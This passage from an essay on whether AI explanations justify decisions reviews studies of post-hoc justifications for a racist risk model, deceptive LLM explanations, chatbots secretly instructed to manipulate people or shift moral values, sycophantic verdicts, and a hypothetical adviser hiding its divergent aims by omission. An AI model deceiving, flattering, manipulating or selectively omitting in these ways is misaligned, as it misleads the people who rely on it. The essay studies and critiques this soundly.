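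They find that EU law requires explanations without defining them and never expressly requires justifications. The AI Act comes closest by referring to accountability, which in law often involves showing that a decision meets established standards. They want decisions to be "justified in the eyes of their recipients", and describe justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable. That description is risky because a false reason can also make a decision acceptable. However, they base their framework partly on Habermas, who would not let a speaker present a false reason as a justification.

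### Acceptance and entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that much of the literature on automated decisions makes this sort of mistake about legitimacy. They ask what entitles the people who control these systems to their power, while many writers follow Weber and discuss whether the public accepts it. Public approval can be mistaken, as it was for Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect people to judge automated systems even less reliably, because they tend to stop questioning things they use every day, take computers to be objective and usually can't inspect a company's software.

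Stone and Mittelstadt argue that deciding well for other people doesn't give anyone the right to do it, much as Darwall did with his example of the financial adviser. This is their reply to writers who discuss whether a system is fair, accurate or efficient. Lazar, whose distinctions they borrow, would agree. He also requires that whoever holds power be entitled to it, but he calls this "authority" where they call it "legitimacy", a word he uses for following proper procedures.

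They assume that power already held legitimately needs no new approval, so CK's phone company can keep choosing its customers under ordinary law. They are concerned with power that automation creates or transfers. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. American judges consult it before trial. By designing COMPAS, the company Northpointe gained influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state.

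Consent can't do much to legitimise power like this, because a defendant has no other court to go to. CK would have had the same difficulty if every phone company had used automated scoring, and poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives. Rawls's public reason doesn't help much either, because someone has to decide how many harmless people a court may detain to avoid releasing one who will reoffend, and reasonable people will disagree about the number. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorisation, because it gives people equal influence over questions they will never agree on.

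Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, knows their argument and still defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. He says openly that he means recognition by the public. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, much as the public questioned social media companies' right to set the rules after they had given many more people a platform. He recommends published rules, impartial review and, for decisions with serious consequences, short letters giving reasons in plain language, though an organisation with something to hide can write such letters too.

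### Defending a model that sorts by race

Zhou and Joachims (2022), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, examined how well an organisation could defend its decisions with letters like that. They imagined one that rates defendants with a secret model, must give each of them a reason, and wants to defend every rating. They used ProPublica's records of people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, which included whether each person reoffended within two years. Of the 6,172 people left after they discarded unsuitable records, they treated 4,937 as the public record of past cases and the other 1,235 as new defendants.

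They rated the new defendants as low-risk or high-risk in four ways. The first was COMPAS's own rating. The second was a perfect model, which rated as high-risk exactly those who went on to reoffend. The third assigned ratings at random. The fourth was racist by design, sorting the defendants by race and giving out as many high-risk ratings as COMPAS had.

Each defendant would learn that past defendants who shared one or two facts with him were significantly more likely to reoffend than defendants in general, or significantly less likely if his rating was low. The facts came from his juvenile record, earlier convictions and current charge, and never included his race, sex or age. He could confirm the claim from the public record, but he wouldn't learn that the organisation had tried every combination of facts and kept one that suited the rating.

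Anyone who tries enough combinations will find some differences that are due to chance, and Zhou and Joachims deliberately did not correct for this. But the method also works with real differences. A man with no juvenile record and six adult convictions might belong to one group that really does reoffend less than average and another that really does reoffend more, and the organisation can mention whichever group supports its decision.

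Zhou and Joachims first assumed that defendants never share information with one another. The organisation could have justified either rating for 846 of the 1,235 defendants, more than two-thirds of them. The racist model gave another 243 people a rating that the organisation could justify, though it could not have justified the opposite one. In total, the organisation could justify 88 per cent of the racist model's ratings, compared with 91 per cent of COMPAS's and 92 per cent of the perfect model's. It could even justify 83 per cent of the random ratings. That is about what one should expect, since a random rating can always be justified for the 846 and for roughly half of the other 389.

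They then supposed that all the records, ratings and justifications were public. An auditor could take each justification, find everyone it described, and see what share of them had received the same rating. When a justification could mention up to three facts, the average share was 62 per cent for the racist model and only 67 per cent for the perfect model. With either model, the organisation would be telling some people that their record made them high-risk while rating many others with the same facts as low-risk.

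Simple reasons fit good decisions badly too. If six out of ten men with the same facts reoffend, a perfect model will rate six as high-risk and four as low-risk, so any reason based on those facts will conflict with some of the ratings. Zhou and Joachims found no natural cut-off that would separate a dishonest organisation from an honest one that kept its reasons short. Requiring the organisation to give everyone a reason, even one that pointed the wrong way, made little difference. Under that requirement, with up to two facts per reason, people who received the same justification had the same rating about 89 per cent of the time with the racist model and 91 per cent with the perfect one.

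The racist model finally stood out when Zhou and Joachims let the justifications mention race.

| Model | Ratings with a supporting reason | Same, with race allowed | Average agreement | Same, with race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 95% | 67% | 69% |
| Racist | 88% | 99% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect | 92% | 95% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83% | 89% | 50% | 50% |

The auditor measures agreement as the share of people fitting a justification who received the same rating. Agreement rose by 30 percentage points for the racist model and hardly changed for the others. Zhou and Joachims warn that it rose somewhat for every model, so a small increase would be hard to interpret. Their racist model was also very crude, and a model that used race only in close cases would presumably produce a smaller increase.

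An auditor could make this comparison without any explanation from the organisation, using only the facts of each case, the ratings and the idea of testing for race. Zhou and Joachims conclude that outsiders with open data would check such a system better than a right to an explanation would. They assumed that a reason would seem satisfactory if it was simple, relevant and true to the public record, but they did not ask any defendants whether the justifications satisfied them. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such reasons persuade real people.

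### What true reasons can hide

None of these justifications would meet the Court of Justice's standard, because they describe past defendants and not the principles "actually applied". The Court's idea of telling people what would have changed the result is harder to abuse. An organisation whose model used only race could not truthfully tell a defendant that one fewer conviction would have made him low-risk. But if the model used both race and convictions, the organisation could truthfully say this and leave out race. CK could not detect such an omission from her own explanation. She would need someone to look at other people's scores, as the Viennese court's expert had proposed, or at least a judge who knew to ask for them.

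Lazar requires that an explanation give people a justified understanding, not merely the feeling of one. The Broward County justifications could give a defendant only that feeling. They also support his view that the whole system often matters more than the single decision, since the discrimination showed up only when Zhou and Joachims compared many cases. But the comparison makes the powerful a less important source of explanations than he suggests. Residents could learn more about his city's flats from a statistician they trust and a table of applications and results than from the housing office's own account. They would still need the housing office to tell them who chose the scoring rules and on what authority, because the table wouldn't show that.

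The justifiability view is still defensible, but only with a demanding standard of justification. If one true consideration in favour of a decision were enough, most of the defendants could have received a justification for whichever rating they got. Babic and colleagues could answer that a model that sorts people by race isn't justifiable, whatever true statements come with its decisions. The audit supports their view, since it exposed the racist model without anyone looking inside it. But then people can't trust a model just because its owner offers good reasons for it. Someone else must also have had access to the data and looked for reasons against the model.

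The experiment supports Stone and Mittelstadt's argument most. If an organisation can find a true and simple reason for nearly nine in ten of a racist model's decisions, people's acceptance of those decisions is very poor evidence that the organisation has any right to make them. Passing the audit would not give it that right either. Even if Northpointe proved that COMPAS ignores race, a voter in Broward County could still ask who had let a software company help decide how many harmless people should wait for trial in jail.

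## Experiments on AI explanations that persuade

The defendants in Zhou and Joachims's study never read the reasons meant for them, but other researchers have shown computer-written explanations to people. Usually a participant rates a claim, reads an explanation of why it is true or false, and rates the claim again. The change in rating shows how convincing the explanation was. Testing whether participants can tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one is harder, because researchers also need to know whether a worse explanation would have convinced them less.

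### False reasons for false labels

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 for "definitely false" to 5 for "definitely true". After each rating, participants saw a verdict from an AI system and could change their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others saw the label and a reason for it. In both groups, some labels were right and some were wrong. The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate a case for and against each of 28 headlines, so that each had an honest explanation and a deceptive one.

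A wrong label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. More than two-thirds of the total change came from the label, which means that participants mostly deferred to a system that had given them no reasons.

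The paper's title makes a bolder claim, that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. Ratings did move further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. However, the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and it counts movement in either direction. Suppose a reader gives a true headline a 4. An honest explanation that it is true can raise her rating by one point at most, while a deceptive explanation that it is false can lower it by three. The deceptive explanation may move her rating further only because it contradicts her first one.

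Logical validity made some difference to how persuasive explanations were. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the label. If a headline says that a town has banned umbrellas, "This is true because the council outlawed them on Tuesday" is valid even if the council didn't, whereas "This is true because it rains there in April" is invalid even if it does rain. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, belief was 0.35 points lower if the reasoning was invalid than if it was valid, which is about as much as deceptive explanations had added on average. For true headlines the difference was 0.31 points, but it was not statistically significant.

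Readers therefore seem to notice when a reason doesn't fit the claim, but a careful liar can give reasons that do. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot bad logic. That would not have helped readers with the valid explanation of the umbrella ban, because they could reject it only by finding out what the council did on Tuesday.

Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were also not significantly better at resisting wrong labels, with or without explanations. The test had three questions of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people can resist the first answer that comes to mind. In earlier research, people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at recognising misinformation. Participants who trusted AI were swayed more by wrong labels without explanations, but the extra effect of an explanation did not detectably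 depend on trust.

People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely than others to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a fluent false explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

The analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them and the same 28 headlines were reused. This makes the results look more certain than they are, which matters most for the weaker findings about logic and knowledge. The researchers also picked the better explanations from a larger batch and measured beliefs only once, straight after the feedback.

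Other studies suggest that explanations can mislead people who are doing a job rather than just glancing at headlines. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news articles tended to side with a GPT model's explanations, and their confidence rose even when the model's labels differed from the reference labels.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators review innovation proposals. According to Okoone's company blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators worked without AI, saw a recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale could make a recommendation more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate,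 and Wright says it may have made them less accurate than the recommendation alone did. Accuracy meant agreement with four experts, but experts can disagree about which inventions are promising.

### Reasons chosen to suit the listener

Bachrach and Baratz thought that a command has authority for a listener if she finds it reasonable by her own values. A computer program can estimate those values and tailor its explanations to them. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested such explanations on 167 people with three prediction tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date.

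To estimate which criteria each participant used, the researchers first watched them decide without help. Participants then made 50 more decisions. For each one, they answered, saw the program's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. The researchers left the predictions unaltered and varied only the explanations, which ranged from one based on the program's own criteria, through three mixtures, to one based on the participant's criteria.

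Suppose the program predicts that a couple won't meet again, mainly because of the gap in their ages. If a participant cares more about hobbies, an adjusted explanation would stress that the couple share few of them. This may be true, and even a good reason to expect no second date, but it isn't why the program made the prediction.

Compared with unadjusted explanations, explanations that were at least three-quarters the participants' own made them agree with the program significantly more often in the income task. In the dating task, agreement rose even when the explanation was only a quarter their own. Adjustment did not significantly change agreement about reoffending, but it made participants trust the program more and feel more satisfied with it. Yang and colleagues note that adjustment also made participants more alike in how easily the program could sway them.

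Every fully adjusted explanation gave the listener reasons she already respected, so it met Bachrach and Baratz's condition. It would have failed the Court of Justice's test for CK's credit score, because the program had not applied the criteria given in the explanation. The experiment doesn't show that adjustment made people's decisions worse, since the program may have been right. But the same adjustment could make a wrong prediction more appealing.

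When Yang and colleagues revealed what they had done, 71.8 per cent of participants objected to it in the reoffending task, and 95.2 per cent thought a system should disclose it there. Participants were more willing to accept it for dating, but still wanted to know about it. This wish for disclosure is close to the condition Rawls put on arguing from other people's beliefs.

A chatbot might try to change a person's values instead of fitting its reasons to them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were. In one case, a manager promoted a relative who had performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift the rating. For the other four, a second chatbot talked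 with them about something unrelated to morality.

The first chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who came back after about two weeks, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The ratings it tried to raise, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings in the control condition barely changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger with time, but neither of the changes between the end of the conversation and the follow-up was statistically significant.

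The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who rates a case 8 when she feels unusually stern will probably rate it lower next time, whatever she discusses in between. The control ratings averaged about 5.5, so high ratings could have drifted down and low ones up without changing the average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out.

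People may become more moderate after talking a case over with anyone, and this is harder to rule out. A participant asked to think about the manager's relative for a few minutes might recall that small family firms often work this way. The control chatbot never discussed the cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking again. Choosing at random which way to push each rating would have helped.

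Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues also conclude from this that participants did not notice the influence. That doesn't follow, because a person can know that a barrister is trying to change her mind and like the barrister no less for it. It is also unclear whether "core" moral values changed. People revised their opinions of particular acts, but the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish those acts.

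### More claims, true or false

A chatbot can give dozens of reasons in a conversation instead of one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how persuasive this makes it in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a chatbot or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

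The chatbots beat every group of human persuaders. The table shows how much each human group raised agreement compared with the control group, and how much more the chatbots raised it.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
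| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. For their second attempt, they had two more four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last figure in the table compares them only with the chatbots in that second experiment.

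The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the chatbots to the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims they made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. These limits changed several things, so the result doesn't prove that making fewer claims was what removed the lead. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, compared with only 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

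Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An automated system did the fact-checking, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation, but they would have to be very common to hide a strong one. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people can't tell good reasons from convincing ones, at least when they can't look anything up.

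The buyer in Grossman's market could catch a lying seller by counting the apples at home. A person who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes is less able to catch a false one, even if she could in principle check each of them.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had also found that when additional training or better instructions made language models more persuasive, they made them less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions by as much as 27 per cent.

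The 2026 experiments found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so this pattern doesn't seem to arise because false claims are more persuasive. It is more likely that a model makes more mistakes when it is under pressure to produce more claims. Someone who has to give five reasons for building a bypass may know five good ones, but if they have to give forty, they will start guessing. They have no incentive to stop at five if listeners can't tell which reasons are guesses.

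The effects of the 2026 conversations mostly wore off. In September, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after they had talked about policy. Among these people, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. But it covered a much longer period and far more people than the Hong Kong study, so it is better evidence about how long such changes last, though it concerned policies rather than moral judgements.

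A temporary effect can still matter if someone acts on it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, but they had already made the first donations.

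All of these people had agreed to take part in a paid study and were talking to strangers. They might have given a political chatbot less attention at home, or given a friend more.

### What a change of belief leaves out

None of this shows that chatbots generally mislead people. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, although others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite two studies by Costello and others. Conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories in the 2024 study, but AI convinced people to believe such theories in the 2026 study.

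Suppose a man thinks that the moon landings were faked. One chatbot explains why the flag seems to wave although there is no air on the moon. Another invents an interview in which a famous sceptic admits that he made the story up. If either convinces the man, he ends up with a true belief and a researcher would record the same change in his rating of the claim, but only the first chatbot has given him a justification.

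To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to keep the conclusion the same while making the reasons worse, as in the test proposed for Green's careful voter. Comparing the honest and deceptive explanations in the headline study doesn't meet this condition, because they argued for opposite conclusions. Comparing valid and invalid explanations for the same kind of false headline comes closer, and in that comparison people did respond to the quality of the explanations.

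Such a test would still be unfair to a man who reasonably relied on a chatbot's excellent record, just as it was unfair to the farmers who relied on their arbitrator's record.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure how a chatbot influences people separately from whether it succeeds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Within this, they contrast rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and uses facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine, with manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason. They consider manipulation harmful in itself because of how it treats the listener, and count any bad result as a further harm.

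Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. About a third of them talked to a version of the model with secret instructions to argue for one side using manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that also had a secret goal, but was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, the researchers invited everyone to act on their opinion, such as by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus.

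To measure manipulation, the researchers had another language model look for eight tactics in the conversations about public policy. These included appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other version.

Instructions to manipulate often did not make the AI more persuasive. On public policy, the versions with and without those instructions both changed opinions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investment, both beat the cards again, and the manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. On health, the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards did.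 The version without the instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's opinions.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief, while vilifying a group of people was associated with larger ones. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. They call it "persuasive efficacy" because either could have changed a participant's mind. Their measure of manipulation is also narrower than their definition, because it counts only eight particular tactics. By the researchers' own account, rational persuasion requires transparent goals. Both versions of the model had secret goals, so neither group received rational persuasion. Yet only 8.8 per cent of the second version's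 replies counted as manipulative.

Some of the cases philosophers discuss would therefore be missed. Dr Rasmussin told his patient a true statistic and appealed to nothing on the list except, perhaps, her fear. The careerist's speech about maternity wards would not appeal to anything on the list. Conversely, a chatbot that warns someone about a real flood might seem to be appealing to fear, and a judge who saw only the transcript would not know whether the flood was real.

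Counting a model's manipulative tactics is still useful, because a company can do it before release and find out whether the model manipulates people without being told to. But a low count doesn't show that people who changed their minds had good reasons to.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

In experiments, researchers give people something to discuss, often with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people choose to ask. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations.

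Among other things, the researchers looked for people handing over their moral judgements to Claude. In mild cases, users occasionally asked for its opinion about values but still made up their own minds. In severe cases, they systematically relied on it to tell them what was right. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. That is rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 of them.

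The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations they had rated moderate or severe. Users asked things like "am I wrong" and "what should I do", most often about people in their own lives. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared actions right or wrong, and told people to leave. Users seldom objected, and they had usually asked for these verdicts without Claude persuading them to.

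Suppose a woman describes a quarrel and asks Claude whether her sister was selfish to miss their father's birthday. Claude replies that the sister was selfish, and the woman thanks it. She may have already thought so and wanted somebody to agree, found Claude's reasons good, or accepted its verdict without considering them. The transcript would look much the same in each case. Claude had also heard only one sister, and the farmer could have objected to an arbitrator who heard only one side.

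Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for distorted judgements, but they also looked for signs of actual distortion. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs about the world. In 0.018 per cent, they found evidence that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. They found no clear case of someone adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values.

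This is weak evidence that users' judgements aren't being distorted, because the researchers could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A woman who had fully adopted Claude's opinion of her sister would see nothing to report, and one who changed her mind a month later would be more likely to call her sister than to tell Claude. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

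In a better test, researchers would ask people what they thought of a quarrel before they consulted a chatbot, and again some months afterwards. They would randomly assign each person to a chatbot that gave verdicts or one that only asked questions. It would also help to get the other sister's side of the story and see whether hearing it changed people's judgements.

Asking users whether they were satisfied would not settle the matter. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Developers have used this kind of feedback to train chatbots. If people like being told that they are right, this training may reward chatbots for saying so.

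## An AI adviser with divergent values: can its explanations be justifications?

A chatbot that learns to tell people they are right, because they reward it for saying so, has acquired something like an aim of its own. An AI system has an aim in this sense if it reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Some systems may develop aims that their users don't share. When such a system gives users reasons for a recommendation, the reasons might justify the recommendation, or they might only persuade users to follow it.

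Whether an AI adviser's explanations can justify its advice depends largely on the kind of reasons it gives. The same system could write a mathematical proof, which a computer then checks line by line, and a well-argued recommendation to a town council, which cannot be checked that way.

### A proof and a flooded street

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of results and included solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the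 others could contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces to an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used.

Lean users write a theorem and its proof as code. A small checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems already proved. Even a model that had learned to mislead mathematicians could not get a false theorem accepted unless it found a bug in the checker. People can therefore believe a theorem with a Lean proof without knowing the model's goals.

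They do need to know which theorem has been proved. Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean sets 3 − 5 equal to 0 when working with them. Lean would therefore accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof would be correct, but most readers would take the theorem to mean something else.

A subtler mismatch affects OpenAI's best-known result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down after a finite time, and published Lean code with the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds a lemma for which the code proves a weaker statement than the paper claims, so the code can't guarantee that the paper's argument works. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, still thinks the code contains a genuine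 solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians have good grounds to believe the theorem, but the paper may not correctly explain why it is true.

The policy recommendation is an invented example. A council asks the same model what to do about River Street, where 60 houses flood every few years. The model recommends buying the houses and pulling them down. Its explanation is that this would cost £11 million, while a flood wall would cost £14 million and push water into 25 houses in the next village. The figures are correct, and both facts are good reasons. But the model leaves out a third option, a small dam upstream that would protect the street for £8 million without flooding anyone else.

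A valid proof stays valid whatever else mathematicians discover, so its reader loses nothing if the model leaves other facts out. The case for buying the houses is what logicians call defeasible, because one further fact can defeat it even if every reason in it remains true. If the model leaves out such a fact, the council could lose a street.

The complaints about OpenAI's release illustrate the difference. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Someone who wants to know how good the model is needs to see those failures alongside the successes, even though the failures have no bearing on whether any particular proof is correct.

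### How the adviser's values could differ

The model might argue from values it does not hold. The council cares about money and safety, and the model appeals to both, although its training has given it no concern for either. To do this, it only needs a good idea of what the council cares about. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what an AI system could infer about their values from the conversations. The system's estimates matched their answers to a standard questionnaire moderately well, though it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Thirteen of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

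Arguing from other people's values is not misleading in itself. An unbeliever can reason honestly from Scripture if she says she is an unbeliever, and a model could include a similar disclaimer on every page. The council would then know to check whether the model had identified the council's values correctly. It would also know not to expect the model to protect the council's money when no one was asking about it.

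It would be worse if the model preferred a different outcome. Suppose training has left it with a strong preference for rivers that run free. It will then argue against the wall and leave out the dam. It may not need to say anything false, because the wall's real flaws are serious enough to make the case against it. The council is in much the same position as the mayor, who learned less from her fire chief's bare word the more his aims differed from hers.

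The model might instead have different standards for what counts as a reason. Families have lived on River Street for four generations, and 48 of the 60 households want to stay. A model that had learned to count only costs and casualties might treat these facts as irrelevant. If the council asked whether it had given every reason it knew of, it could truthfully answer yes. It would also withdraw any figure that turned out to be wrong, and it would keep its influence even if it fully disclosed its aims, so several of the signs that might expose a manipulator would be absent. Careful councillors might notice that nobody had mentioned the families, but only if they already thought that the families mattered.

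Mathematicians have met a mild version of this problem. They want a proof to show them why a theorem is true, but the proof checker Lean will accept one that nobody understands. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee of Monash University could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Mathematicians still agree that a correct formal proof establishes that a theorem is true and want understanding in addition, whereas the families on River Street are asking for something that would change the answer.

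### Sound reasons, whoever gives them

If a wall would flood 25 houses in the next village, that is true whether the council hears it from a hydrologist, a child or an AI with divergent values. Once an engineer has confirmed the figure, the council has a reason not to build the wall, and it can give that reason to anyone who asks. Anyone who ignored the warning because of its source would be putting other people's homes at risk.

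The same is true of a longer argument if its listeners can follow each step. The mayor could accept a correction to her arithmetic from a fire chief whose motives she distrusted. Lean makes this possible even for arguments too long or difficult for anyone to follow.

An adviser with divergent values can therefore give reasons that justify a decision, as rivals, enemies and salesmen often do. It is harder to say whether the council is justified in following the model's recommendation after hearing only the reasons the model selected.

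### What the council cannot see or check

Every adviser chooses what to mention, and a human engineer with a deadline would also have left things out. Councillors can ask the model for the best case against buying the houses. If it had only been brief, that request would probably bring up the dam. But if it favours a free river, it could offer three weak objections and still appear balanced. The council therefore needs another source that knows about dams and doesn't share the model's preference.

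Knowing what anyone had told the model to do would also help the council. The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model. A Lean proof is equally good whatever the prompt was, but if a building firm had secretly instructed the council's model to recommend demolition, the council would have a good reason to start again.

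The model may also give more reasons than anyone has time to check. Suppose it gives the council 40, two of which are false, and the clerk has time to check eight. If she picks them at random, her chance of finding a false one is 1 − (32 × 31)/(40 × 39), or about 36 per cent, which is poor protection for one town. But if ten towns with the same problem received the same 40 reasons, and each clerk checked her own random eight, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one clerk would find a false reason and could warn the other towns.

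People have always relied on one another's checking in this way; very few of us have checked for ourselves that smoking causes cancer. Relying on others is much less useful when a model writes different reasons for every town, because what a clerk finds out in one town may not help clerks elsewhere assess the reasons they have received. Keeping a public record of the advice would restore some of the protection that shared checking provides.

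Even experts can have too much to check. An association for "human mathematics", quoted by Infobae, complained that publishing over 700 files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Sometimes outsiders cannot check anything. Late in October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a physics framework, rests on firm mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. If it is correct, the theorem already has a justification, but until other mathematicians can read the proof, they have little more than the company's word for that. Friedrich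 allowed reasons to stay unspoken, but unspoken reasons don't seem to be enough here.

### Telling explanation from manipulation

An adviser might also change the values by which people judge it. In experiments, chatbots have slightly shifted some of people's moral judgements. If the model discussed rivers with the councillors every week for a year, they might come to care less about old streets, and would then find its advice excellent by their own values.

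One could reply that people's values also change for good reasons. A councillor who visits the next village and sees its damp kitchens may start to care more about the people there, and be glad of it. A rule against changing anyone's values would stop the model from suggesting the visit, so the rule would have to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

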